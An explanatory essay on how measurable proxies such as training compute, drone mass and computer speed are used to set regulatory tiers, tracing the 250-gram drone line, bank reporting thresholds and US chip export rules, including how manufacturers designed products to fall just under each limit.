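# Which observable quantities could tier AI oversight the way mass tiers drones

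## Proxies, thresholds and tiers

Risk-based regulation places heavy duties on things that can do a lot of harm and light duties, or none, on things that can do little. Medicines, aircraft, banks and dams all come under some version of it, and since about 2023 legislators have been extending it to artificial intelligence. Regulators want duties to rise with *hazard*, the capacity of a thing to cause harm, regardless of how likely the harm is. No instrument measures hazard directly, so they measure something else. Aviation authorities weigh drones and relax the rules below 250 grams. The European Union counts the operations used to train an AI model and sets a threshold at 10²⁵. Whether any measurable quantity can do for AI what weight does for drones is still an open question, though laws already depend on the answer.

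A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of a hazard that nobody can measure directly. Bar staff ask for a birth date, for example, because they can't test a customer's judgement. A *threshold* is the value of the proxy at which obligations change, such as age 18 for voting in most countries. A *tier* is the set of obligations that applies between two thresholds, as in an income-tax bracket. Bommasani (2023) points out in *Drawing Lines*, an early essay on tiers for AI models, that American tax brackets stay usable because the government adjusts them by formula as a price index rises.

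Other thresholds stay fixed after they are set. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, a figure the Treasury set in 1972. According to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the Treasury has never adjusted the figure for inflation, which would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023. This is *drift*, a change over time in how much hazard a fixed value of a proxy stands for. In 1972, $10,000 in cash was a remarkable sum, but now it is the price of a used car. Banks file about 62% more of these reports than in fiscal year 2002, and GAO thinks inflation may be part of the reason. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the Treasury was considering higher reporting thresholds and some allowance for how long a bank has known its customer (AML stands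 for anti-money-laundering).

The bank counter also illustrates other ways a threshold can fail. A customer with $18,000 who deposits half on Monday and half on Tuesday is *gaming* the threshold, which means lowering the measured value without lowering the hazard to match. Forty deposits of $9,900 in a month and hardly any of $10,100 are an example of *bunching*, an unusual number of cases just below a threshold and a statistical sign of gaming. A restaurant owner who deposits $12,000 of legitimate earnings after a holiday weekend is a *false positive*, a harmless case in a strict tier. A drug dealer who never deposits more than $6,000 is a *false negative*, a hazardous case in a lenient tier.

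*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of the leading AI companies, applies the same two errors to AI. A company whose real risk is low may face heavy audits, while a company more dangerous than anyone has noticed may face weak audits or none. The paper accepts that any threshold will produce some of both. Regulators use imperfect proxies anyway because they are easier to administer and explain, and because a company can predict how it will be classified.

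### How an AI model is made, and when each quantity appears

Developers build a general-purpose AI model in stages that overlap in practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they first gather and clean data, much of it from the internet. They then pretrain the model, which at this point is a huge array of adjustable numbers. The model processes billions or trillions of examples while software nudges the numbers to improve its guesses. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

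A language model is trained to guess the next piece of text, and the average error in its guesses is the *pretraining loss*. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic steps used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in a week would therefore take about 53,000 such chips.

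Pretraining yields a base model with broad knowledge but little polish. In *post-training*, developers train it further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can add as much capability as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A *capability evaluation*, which tests what a model can do and often checks for a dangerous skill, is therefore most informative after post-training, when the model is close to the form people will use.

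A model needs other software around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, filters and web access. Developers can also turn a model into an *agent* by giving it a goal, memory and tools such as a browser, and letting it plan and act over many steps. This stage adds two more quantities. *Tool access* is the set of outside systems the AI can read from or act on, such as files, payments or machinery, and *autonomy level* is how far it acts without a person deciding or approving each step. Finally, the developer deploys the system inside its own company or to customers. *Deployment reach* is the number of people or organisations that use it.

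| Stage | What happens | Quantity that first exists |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A company raises money, hires staff and budgets a training run | Company size; an estimate of training compute |
| Pretraining | The model learns from a mass of data | Pretraining loss; a measured figure for pretraining compute |
| Post-training | Developers refine the model and test it | Capability scores for the model people will use |
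| Integration | Developers or customers connect the model to tools and set its permissions | Tool access; autonomy level |
| Deployment | People start to use the system | Deployment reach |

Unlike the other quantities in the table, tool access and autonomy belong to a particular installation. The same model can have read-only access to files in one office and authority to make payments in another, and a customer may be able to change its tool access or autonomy in an afternoon. Capability is also less fixed than the table implies. Many recent models do better when they spend more computation answering a question, so a score depends partly on how much computation the tester allowed.

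### The California report's typology and tests

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill on frontier AI (the most capable models) and asked three experts to lead a study of how the state should govern the technology. The resulting paper, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. It sorts the candidate quantities into four kinds, a scheme that Bommasani had sketched two years earlier.

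A *developer* threshold sorts companies, for instance by headcount. American workplace-safety rules partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs. A *cost* threshold sorts products by what went into making them, and the usual AI example is training compute. A *model* threshold sorts finished products by how they perform in tests, much as American law limits lead in the parts of toys that children can touch to 100 parts per million. An *impact* threshold sorts products by their effects in the world. In practice this often means counting users, as the EU does for online platforms.

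Some quantities don't fit the scheme neatly. Its example of a cost threshold from another field is the Clean Air Act permit threshold of 100 or 250 tons of pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant, but tons of pollutant are a much closer measure of harm than the price of a chemical plant. Autonomy and tool access also have no obvious place in the scheme, because they describe an installation, while its four kinds of threshold describe a company, a budget, a model and a public. Impact is the closest fit, since Bommasani and colleagues say in discussing it that the type of use matters as well as the amount.

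They then set out three practical tests. *Determination time* is the earliest point in a system's life when anyone can know the quantity. Developers who know early can prepare, but those who learn only after release that a rule on handling training data applied to them can no longer comply with it. *Measurability* covers how hard the quantity is to measure and how far people agree on how to measure it. *External verifiability* is whether someone other than the regulated party can measure it. They warn that letting companies judge for themselves whether a rule covers them can lead to widespread inaction, and cite an earlier AI rule in New York that took this approach.

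Researchers disagree about whether outsiders can more easily verify training compute or the results of model evaluations. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that outsiders can rerun a risk evaluation, whereas checking training compute may require someone to monitor the developer's machines. Heim and Koessler count verifiability among the strengths of compute, because a cloud provider can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model or the data, while testing capabilities may require access to sensitive details. Both views seem right, depending on who is checking. A university laboratory can repeat a public test but cannot count chip-hours in someone else's data centre, and the data centre's owner is in the opposite position. Compute rules have so far made little use of either kind of check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the European, American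 and British approaches all rely on developers' self-reported figures.

The California report's main advice is to choose a quantity that suits the rule's aim. If legislators want to shelter start-ups, they can use headcount or revenue. If they fear that criminals will misuse a particular skill, they should test for that skill, and if they fear disruption from mass adoption, they should measure adoption. But policymakers have used training compute as a proxy for capability, misuse and downstream harm, sometimes all at once. Some of the disagreement over compute thresholds probably arises because people have different harms in mind.

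### Closeness, drift and the cheapest way under the line

The California tests establish whether a regulator can measure a quantity in time and trust the result. The number of letters in a model's name would pass all three, since it is available early, easy to count and open to anyone, but it would be worthless for setting oversight tiers. A regulator therefore also needs to know how closely a quantity follows the harm, how fast it drifts, and what the easiest way is to stay under the threshold.

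Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which training compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. If, for illustration, each correlation were 0.8, the relationships were linear and the errors at each link were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Compute would then account for roughly a quarter of the variation in risk, while a capability score, one link away, would account for 64%. Nobody has good values for the real correlations. In 2023 Bommasani could find no demonstration that compute reliably predicts results on risk tests, let alone effects on society. Even capabilities would predict risk imperfectly, because risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well a society can defend itself.

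The quantities most closely tied to harm tend to be available late or hard to measure, and researchers have not agreed on which trade-off to accept. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) finds three camps on compute thresholds. Some researchers think the thresholds work if regulators design them well, some would drop them as poor proxies, and some would keep them only in combination with something closer to risk. He suggests looking at hybrids, such as a threshold based on both compute and test results.

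A fixed threshold can become too strict or too lax over time. Inflation has eroded the value of the $10,000 bank reporting threshold, so it produces more false positives. Training compute thresholds mainly become too lax, because better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of computation and stronger models fall below the line each year. But Heim and Koessler note that the threshold should rise if defences improve or if experience shows that models just above it are less dangerous than feared. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a metric that works today may work less well in a year. For this reason, Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to be able to replace the metric as well as change the threshold.

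The easiest way to get under a threshold is sometimes harmless. A manufacturer that makes a drone lighter to escape a rule also makes it hit people less hard. A proxy that companies can lower only by lowering the hazard is about the best a regulator can hope for. Heim and Koessler claim something close to this for training compute, since with a given set of algorithms less compute means less capability, whereas a developer might lower a benchmark score without changing the model much. But *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that identifies four ways to build a highly capable model below a compute threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller existing model and using more computation when the model is run.

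### Lines that start an inquiry and lines that settle one

How good a proxy has to be depends on what happens when something crosses the threshold. Some thresholds only trigger a closer look. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, begins its ecological risk assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out the full study only if it does. Other thresholds decide the outcome directly, such as the lead limit above which nobody may sell a toy.

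Heim and Koessler derive a rule of thumb from this difference. Crude proxies should impose light, reversible duties, such as notifying the government or running tests, and closer proxies should determine the more burdensome ones. They would let a compute threshold trigger a few precautions, provided the developer can drop them if the tests turn out well. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats compute as an initial filter and rejects it as a direct basis for high-stakes decisions about acceptable risk.

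The arrangement makes false positives tolerable, since a harmless model that crosses the first threshold only means some paperwork and testing for its developer. It helps much less with false negatives. If only models above the first threshold get the second test, a dangerous model below it is never examined closely, however good that test is. This is a reason to set the screening threshold low, even though that means more paperwork, and to have another way to bring in a model that the screen missed.

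Some proposals use compute for more than screening. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which surveys eight proposals for international AI agreements, separates *regulated* thresholds, above which developers need a licence or must accept monitoring, from *strict* ones, above which the activity is forbidden. The four proposals that give figures would all ban training above some amount of compute, and three of them also set a regulated threshold at a hundredth of that amount. One of these three would forbid training at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the other two would begin to monitor it.

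## Drone mass and the 250-gram line

The best-known drone threshold, 250 grams, originally triggered a very light duty, filling in a registration form. American law forbids anyone to fly an unregistered aircraft, and in 2012 Congress confirmed that hobby drones are aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) didn't enforce the requirement against hobbyists until sales rose sharply. It expected Americans to buy 1.6 million hobby drones in 2015, about half of them in the last three months of the year. That October, it announced that hobbyists would have to register, and it set up a task force to work out how they would do so and which drones were harmless enough to exempt.

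The task force had 25 members, including drone makers, retailers, airline pilots and police chiefs, and met from 3 to 5 November. According to the FAA's *Task Force Recommendations Final Report* (2015), the members considered sorting drones by speed, kinetic energy, payload, flight time and equipment such as cameras and GPS. They also considered whether a drone could fly very high, out of its operator's sight or autonomously. They chose mass largely because owners would find a weight limit easy to understand and apply, and so would be more likely to obey it.

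The FAA had also asked the public which drones should have to be registered. *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015), the rule that followed in December, summarises the replies. Proposed weight limits ran from 60 grams to 150 pounds (68 kilograms). Many people wanted to register only drones that could fly beyond the operator's sight, and others proposed autonomous flight, hovering or a camera as the criterion. One person proposed an online calculator that would calculate impact energy from a drone's mass, top speed and maximum height.

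The replies also show why such schemes are harder to run than a weight limit. The same body can fly very differently with another battery, motor or propeller, so an owner might have to check the rules again after every repair. Some beginners' drones use GPS to hold steady, so a stricter tier for drones with GPS would have included some of the safer machines. The FAA decided that combining weight with other factors would be difficult to implement and could cause confusion. It also worried that exclusions based on speed or altitude could stifle innovation.

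### From grams to deaths per flight hour

A falling drone speeds up until air resistance balances its weight, and then falls at a steady speed, its terminal velocity V. Let m be the drone's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), ρ the density of air (1.225 kg/m³) and S the area the drone presents to the air. C is its drag coefficient, which is low for a streamlined body and high for an awkward one. The forces balance when

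mg = ½ρSCV²

which gives V² = 2mg/(ρSC). Kinetic energy is ½mV², so the energy of the falling drone is

E = m²g/(ρSC)

The task force assumed a body of 10 by 20 centimetres, so S = 0.02 m², and a drag coefficient of 0.3. A 250-gram drone then falls at about 25.8 metres per second and hits the ground with about 83 joules of kinetic energy ((0.25² × 9.81) ÷ (1.225 × 0.02 × 0.3)). A 100-gram drone of the same size hits with about 13 joules.

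The task force based the limit on a 2012 report by the American research organisation MITRE, which drew on a British military study of explosions. According to these sources, an object carrying 80 joules has a 30% chance of killing a person it hits on the head. Solving the equation for 80 joules gives 245 grams, which rounds to 250.

Because the formula squares the mass, a drone that is twice as heavy but the same size lands with four times the energy. Heavier drones are usually bigger too, so the air slows them more. If a drone keeps its shape and density as it grows, doubling the mass multiplies the energy by about 2.5. In both cases, impact energy increases with mass by a roughly predictable amount.

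The task force then estimated how often such a drone would kill someone:

deaths per flight hour = failures per hour × people per m² × area of drone × share of people exposed × chance that a hit kills

It assumed one failure every 100 hours, a density of 0.0039 people per square metre (10,000 per square mile, a crowded city), and one person in five outdoors and unprotected. With the drone's area of 0.02 m² and the 30% lethality, this gives

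0.01 × 0.0039 × 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.3 ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁸

or about one death in 21 million flight hours. The members found this acceptable. It lies between the 10⁻⁹ that regulators accept for commercial air transport and the 5 × 10⁻⁵ or so that private and other small-scale flying actually produces.

Mass has surprisingly little influence on that result because it acts through the last factor, the chance that a hit kills, which cannot exceed 1. A drone of the same size that killed everyone it hit would raise the figure only to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, still about 300 times lower than the rate for small-scale flying. The 250-gram line therefore depends almost entirely on the decision to treat 80 joules as the limit.

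### Objections from pilots and from DJI

The calculation covers only people on the ground. The task force left out collisions with aircraft, including drones sucked into engines, because it had no data on them, and members from manned aviation said this worried them. Both sides used birds as a comparison. Agricultural pilots told the FAA that a mallard, which weighs between 1.6 and 3.5 pounds, can break through the windshield of a crop-spraying plane. Some task force members argued that small and medium birds almost never cause fatal accidents, although billions of them share the air with planes.

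Other members thought 250 grams was too strict because it would force people to register toys, which would make the scheme look silly. Some wanted no exemption at all. Several complained that they had no time to check the assumptions. The FAA adopted the number anyway and said new research or experience might lead it to reconsider.

In December 2016, *Defining a Lowest-Risk UAS Category* (Stockwell and Schulman, 2016) argued for a line at about 2.2 kilograms instead of 250 grams (a UAS is an unmanned aircraft system). Stockwell and Schulman worked for DJI, the Chinese company that leads the civilian drone market. DJI had sat on the task force, and it had an obvious commercial interest in a higher line. According to the paper, most drones then flying weighed 2.5 kilograms or less, so the change would probably have freed much of DJI's market from the rules. The paper's arithmetic is still worth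 following despite that interest.

Stockwell and Schulman first question the drag coefficient of 0.3, which suits a sports car. A cube has a coefficient of about 1, and a quadcopter is not streamlined either, because its arms and propellers stick out. With a coefficient of 1, the energy of a 250-gram drone drops from 83 joules to 25, and the 80-joule limit corresponds to about 450 grams. A drone of that weight would also be larger, which raises the weight limit to 550 grams. They then argue that a drone tends to rotate when it hits someone and may pass on only a third of its energy. On that assumption, the limit rises to 1.1 kilograms.

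They also traced the 30% figure to a 1968 study of casualties in a nuclear war. It passed from there to a council of missile-range commanders, then to an American explosives board, then to the British study, and finally to MITRE. The 1968 researchers had fairly good data on steel balls and other objects lighter than 10 grams, and they extrapolated from it to pieces of building debris weighing 50 kilograms. They also assumed that the war had destroyed the health system, so that even superficial wounds would kill one in ten of the people who had them.

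Stockwell and Schulman check the curve behind the 30% figure against the bean-bag rounds that police fire to subdue people. One such round carries about 162 joules, and the curve implies it would kill 80% of the people it hits. But in American records for 1985 to 2000, bean bags and similar munitions caused 782 injuries and eight deaths. Stockwell and Schulman conclude that 200 joules is a more sensible limit, which translates to a mass limit of 2.2 kilograms for a larger drone under the one-third assumption.

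The paper's point about drag is hard to dispute, and a curve that assumes a nuclear war is a poor guide to peacetime drone accidents. But the one-third figure rests on research the paper calls preliminary. The 30% figure was for a blow to the head, which a falling drone is quite likely to hit, while police rounds can hit anywhere on the body. The paper's calculation, like the task force's, also leaves out collisions with aircraft. The 250-gram limit was probably too strict for drones that fall on people, perhaps by a factor of two to four, but nobody could say whether it was too lax for drones that hit planes.

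The paper applies the task force's risk formula to the most and least favourable plausible values. The result is about 10⁻¹³ deaths per hour for an experienced pilot flying a small drone in an empty park, and about 10⁻² for a novice flying a larger one over a busy beach. Population density accounts for four of the eleven powers of ten between these estimates, and the chance that a hit kills accounts for two. Where a drone flies therefore affects the risk more than its weight does, but a manufacturer can't label a drone with where it will be flown.

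### From a registration form to flight rules

All members of the task force agreed that the 250-gram line was for registration only, and that the FAA should not use it for operating restrictions or categories "unless safety concerns require the FAA to take appropriate action". Stockwell and Schulman quote this warning without the exception, which makes it look more absolute than it was.

Other countries were not obliged to adopt the 250-gram line, but within about a year it had appeared in a draft regulation from the European Union's aviation agency, in new Russian rules and in reports of Canadian plans. In a later DJI article, Schulman says that many countries made the registration line their threshold for drone rules in general. Canada now lets people fly drones under 250 grams without a pilot certificate in most cases, and Britain lets them fly such drones over strangers. The United States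 also requires hobby drones above the line to broadcast their identity and position by radio, according to DroneXL's *DJI Mini 5 Pro's 250-Gram Problem*.

This goes against the advice that crude proxies should trigger only light obligations. A committee chose the 250-gram limit in three days to decide who should register online, and regulators now also use it to help decide who may fly over strangers. Austria instead exempted aircraft with less than 79 joules of kinetic energy. That limit tracks the hazard more closely because it accounts for speed, but owners can't check it with a kitchen scale, as they can with mass.

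### Building to 249 grams

In October 2019 DJI launched the Mavic Mini, a folding camera drone that weighed 249 grams. American hobbyists could fly it without registering, though commercial operators still had to register. DJI said it had made the drone light for safety. The Drone Girl's *249 gram Mavic Mini was designed for safety, DJI says* agrees that lighter drones are safer but doubts that safety was the only motive, because DJI also sold a 199-gram version in Japan, where the line was then 200 grams. In the South China Morning Post's *Why is the lightest Mavic Mini only available in Japan?*, a DJI representative confirmed that the company had made the Japanese model to fit the regulations. That model was the same size as the standard drone but had a smaller battery and could fly for 18 minutes instead of 30.

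Drones bunch at 249 and 199 grams, just under the weight limits. Most of this isn't gaming, because cutting weight reduces the energy of an impact. By the task force's formula, a 199-gram drone lands with 36% less energy than a 249-gram drone of the same size. But owners could easily put the weight back. The product reviewer DC Rainmaker noted that the standard battery also worked in the 199-gram Japanese drone but put it over the limit.

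Safety equipment is different because it also adds weight, and one gap in its coverage is on record. In May 2019 DJI (2019) promised to fit receivers that warn the pilot of approaching planes and helicopters, but only in new models above 250 grams. The lightest drones were therefore excluded, and the task force had also left the risk of collisions with aircraft out of its calculations.

The Mavic Mini also lacked forward obstacle sensors, which DJI had put in all its drones for nearly four years. The trade site DroneDJ (2019) stated that the design had no space or weight to spare for them, and DC Rainmaker guessed the same from some empty recesses in the shell. Neither was quoting DJI, and at $399 the company may have left the sensors out to save money. The weight limit does create one clear perverse incentive, which is to fly without propeller guards. The drone's 249 grams did not include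 the guards, but the American rule counts everything attached at take-off, so an owner who fitted them for safety would have had to register.

DJI kept its Mini series under 250 grams for several generations. It advertised the 2025 Mini 5 Pro at 249.9 grams, but the drone weighed 252 or 253 grams on buyers' kitchen scales. An anonymous source told DroneXL that two late changes, new propellers and a better speaker for the start-up sound, had each added about two grams. DJI's engineers had already replaced steel screws with aluminium ones and metal shielding with foil tape to save weight.

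Regulators disagreed on how to respond. DroneXL reports that the European agency allows a 3% manufacturing tolerance, which covers drones up to 257.5 grams, and let the Mini 5 Pro stay in the lightest class. The British regulator allows no tolerance, and Canada told pilots to check the weight themselves. A 253-gram drone lands with only about 2% more energy than a 250-gram one, so the duties jump at the line but the hazard does not. Still, ordinary customers caught the error within weeks using kitchen scales, which is a strong point in favour of mass.

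### Lower lines in Japan and Britain

A mass threshold stays reliable over time only for the harm a drone can do by falling, because the energy of a falling 200-gram object doesn't change from year to year. In June 2022 Japan lowered its threshold from 200 grams to 100. The transport ministry's *Handbook for Unmanned Aircraft Registration* (MLIT, 2022) explains that drones under 200 grams had improved, that some could now fly stably outdoors, and that the ministry expected many more of them. The ministry also wanted to be able to trace the owners of drones that flew where they shouldn't. The danger from a falling 150-gram drone hadn't increased, but such a drone could now reach more places and do more things there.

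The new threshold covered DJI's 199-gram model, which had sold very well according to DroneXL (2020). Manufacturers then began designing drones to weigh less than the new threshold. The trade site DRONE.jp (2024) reported that Zero Zero Robotics had cut its HoverAir X1 camera drone from 125 grams to 99 to fit the Japanese rules. When the company later brought the 99-gram version to Britain, it pointed out that the drone was below the main registration thresholds there, as BikeRadar's *This tiny new HoverAir drone weighs only 99g* reports.

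Those thresholds had just moved as well. From January 2026 anyone in Britain who flies a drone of 100 grams or more must pass a free online theory test, which previously applied from 250 grams. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Regulator calls on new and existing drone users to learn new rules* estimates that the change could affect up to 500,000 people. The full scheme, as the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Getting what you need to fly legally* sets it out, uses two weights and a camera:

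| Weight of drone | Theory test | Registration | Flying over uninvolved people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 g | Recommended | Optional | Allowed |
| 100 g to under 250 g, no camera | Required | Optional | Allowed |
| 100 g to under 250 g, with camera | Required | Required | Allowed |
| 250 g to under 25 kg | Required | Required | Only with a suitable class mark |

Britain still uses the 250-gram threshold to decide who may fly over people, the purpose it fits best, but now uses a lower threshold to decide who should know the rules.

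The last cell of the table refers to class marks, a second way of sorting drones. New models in Britain must carry one, and the classes correspond to those of the EU, which combine mass with limits on speed and other design features. This system lets some heavier drones fly closer to people. A drone in the British class UK2 must normally stay 30 metres from uninvolved people, but it may fly as close as 5 metres if the pilot switches it to a low-speed mode. The EU also considers sensors, and DC Rainmaker noted in 2019 that the EU's proposed exemption for drones below 250 grams would not apply to those with cameras. The FAA had rejected combinations of this kind in 2015 as too confusing. They have become easier to run because the manufacturer does most of the sorting before the sale, and the owner only has to read a label.

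### Spying, attacks and swarms

A camera barely changes the harm a falling drone can do, so the British and European camera rules are presumably there to protect privacy. In 2015 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, told the FAA that size is a poor guide to privacy risk, and that smaller drones are better at watching people without being noticed. If so, privacy risk rises as mass falls, and an exemption for the lightest drones leaves out some of those best suited to spying. The FAA replied that its rule dealt only with registration, and left privacy to a separate federal effort to draw up voluntary good practice.

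Mass is also a poor guide to the risk of deliberate attack. In April 2015 Yasuo Yamamoto, protesting against nuclear power, flew a drone carrying slightly radioactive sand onto the roof of the Japanese prime minister's office. Akihabara News' *Japan Easing Up on Drone Laws* links the incident to that December's rules, which restricted drones over 200 grams in cities, near airports and above 150 metres. The danger of such a flight depends on what the drone carries and what the pilot intends, neither of which can be inferred from the drone's mass. Registration is not much help either, since someone planning an attack can choose not to register.

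Finally, a mass limit on each drone does not restrict how many drones one person flies. A thousand Mavic Minis together weigh about a quarter of a tonne, but each is under the 250-gram line. In 2015, a member of the public warned the FAA that a single control station would soon be able to steer a swarm of light drones, which could endanger a full-size aircraft if they flew into its path.

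## Computing speed in export controls on computers and chips

American export officials have faced a version of the swarm problem with computers. The United States has long restricted sales of fast computers because they help other countries design nuclear weapons, break codes and run military operations. In the 1990s it decided which machines needed an export licence by their *composite theoretical performance* (CTP), a speed expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The maker calculated this figure from the machine's design, without having to run a program.

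### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing for Congress, traces the limit through its many increases. In 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. The limits given below for 1996 and later are those for the third tier, about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel.

| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Main reason |
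|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | The Commerce Department's definition of a high-performance computer |
| 1994 | 1,500 | New technology and a wider range of uses |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian | The end of the Cold War and the spread of fast computers worldwide |
| Mid-1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian | Industry's fear of losing Chinese sales |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers | Faster mass-market chips expected within six months |
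| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | A 26,000-MTOPS machine expected in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | President Clinton saw no meaningful standard and wanted to end the controls |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Servers with 32 processors expected that year |

The limit rose 974-fold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Inflation eroded the value of the $10,000 bank threshold, but a 2,000-MTOPS computer could run the same weapons program in 1999 as in 1996, so it could do just as much harm. Refusing to sell it achieved less, however, because the buyer could get a similar machine elsewhere. Officials raised the limit mostly to keep up with what they could still control.

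GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) describes how the White House arrived at the limit of 28,000 MTOPS. Industry had told the government that an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 MTOPS would soon be widely available, and the White House set the limit slightly higher. A 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce departments had listed 172 military applications that ran on computers up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them on machines above 20,000. The law required the president to tell Congress about all the military uses, but his report covered 22.

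The industry forecasts were sometimes wrong too. The increase to 190,000 relied on a claim that ten named companies would sell 32-processor servers by early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that only Unisys was making one when GAO checked with the companies that May. Commerce officials said they had done no formal study of foreign supply because industry had made its case informally.

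### A desktop computer over the supercomputer limit

In 1999 Apple released the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that counted as a supercomputer under the export rules. The rules kept even the slowest model out of 50 countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban*. Apple made an advertisement about the restriction, in which the narrator called Pentium PCs harmless and said the Pentagon wanted to keep the G4 out of the wrong hands, according to Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40*.

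President Clinton had already approved a higher limit, but part of it could not take effect until early 2000. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. The president could raise that figure only six months after justifying the change to Congress. The Bureau of Export Administration (1999) raised one licence limit to 6,500 MTOPS on 3 August, but the notification limit therefore could not rise for about 180 days. For most of the 50 countries, Apple's "ban" was probably closer to a ten-day wait in which several departments could object and force the company to apply for a licence.

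Still, a rule meant for weapons laboratories had applied to a computer that people bought to edit photographs. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. All of these would have exceeded the 1996 limit for military buyers, and many would have exceeded the limit for civilian buyers.

### Clusters and the formula of 2006

GAO's main criticism in 2000 was that the rules applied to each machine separately. Engineers could link many small computers, none of which needed a licence, into a cluster that worked as one large computer. They had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts, two and a half times the new limit of 28,000. GAO published a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a third-tier country. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective. It also found MTOPS invalid even for single machines,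 because the measure depended heavily on a chip's clock rate and ignored how fast data moved between the machine's parts.

It was less clear how far clusters undermined the controls. Officials at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build, and a Defense Department analysis in October 2001 found that clusters did not match stand-alone supercomputers. In its 2002 report, GAO objected that the higher limit would let countries buy machines they had struggled to build, which, if true, means the old limit had still been restricting their access to computing power.

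In 2006 the United States replaced CTP with *adjusted peak performance* (APP), which it had agreed with about 40 other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains the reasoning. (The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.) For each processor, the exporter takes the peak speed R in trillions of operations a second, counting only additions and multiplications of long, 64-bit numbers. The exporter multiplies R by a weight W and adds up the results:

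APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + …

W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and 0.3 for any other kind. The bureau gave vector processors the higher weight because machines using them did better at some important scientific and military work. With the limit at 0.75, a vector machine needed a licence above 0.83 trillion operations a second (0.75 ÷ 0.9) and any other machine above 2.5 trillion (0.75 ÷ 0.3). The formula ignored short numbers because cheap PC chips had become very good at processing them for video and sound, which had inflated the chips' CTP scores.

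Officials had also considered formulas that included the speed of memory or of the connections between processors. They rejected these because the terms were hard to define and the calculation needed data that manufacturers kept to themselves. They also largely gave up trying to control clusters, and set the limit at 0.75 partly because Chinese clusters of ordinary parts were already on the list of the world's fastest computers. According to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, the participating governments agreed to raise this limit too in December 2009.

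### Nvidia's A800 and H800

In October 2022 the bureau turned to AI chips. The chips that train a large model constantly exchange results, so this time the rule also covered the connections between chips. A chip needed a licence for China if its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processed, was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

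The controls covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid them by changing a chip to fail one. Within about a month it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it slowed the links on its next chip, the H100, to make the H800, which had more than three times the controlled speed but needed no licence. The slower links were a handicap, but engineers could write software to work around them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

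### Total processing performance and performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which followed in October 2023, revised the rule. The bureau dropped the test of links and kept the speed score, which it now called *total processing performance* (TPP):

TPP = 2 × M × L

M is the peak number of multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions, and L is the length of the numbers in bits. The 2 is there because each multiply-and-add counts as two operations. If a chip works twice as fast on numbers half as long, its TPP is the same at both lengths, so its manufacturer gains nothing by quoting one instead of the other. *Performance density* is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres.

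The bureau used density to stop buyers from getting around the TPP limit by clustering a larger number of small, efficient chips, each below the limit. Exporters now needed a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. For a milder band below that, exporters to China had to notify the government, which could then demand a licence. This band began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

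The H100 performs about 494.75 trillion multiply-and-add operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. The chip covers 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. Each figure is more than three times its limit.

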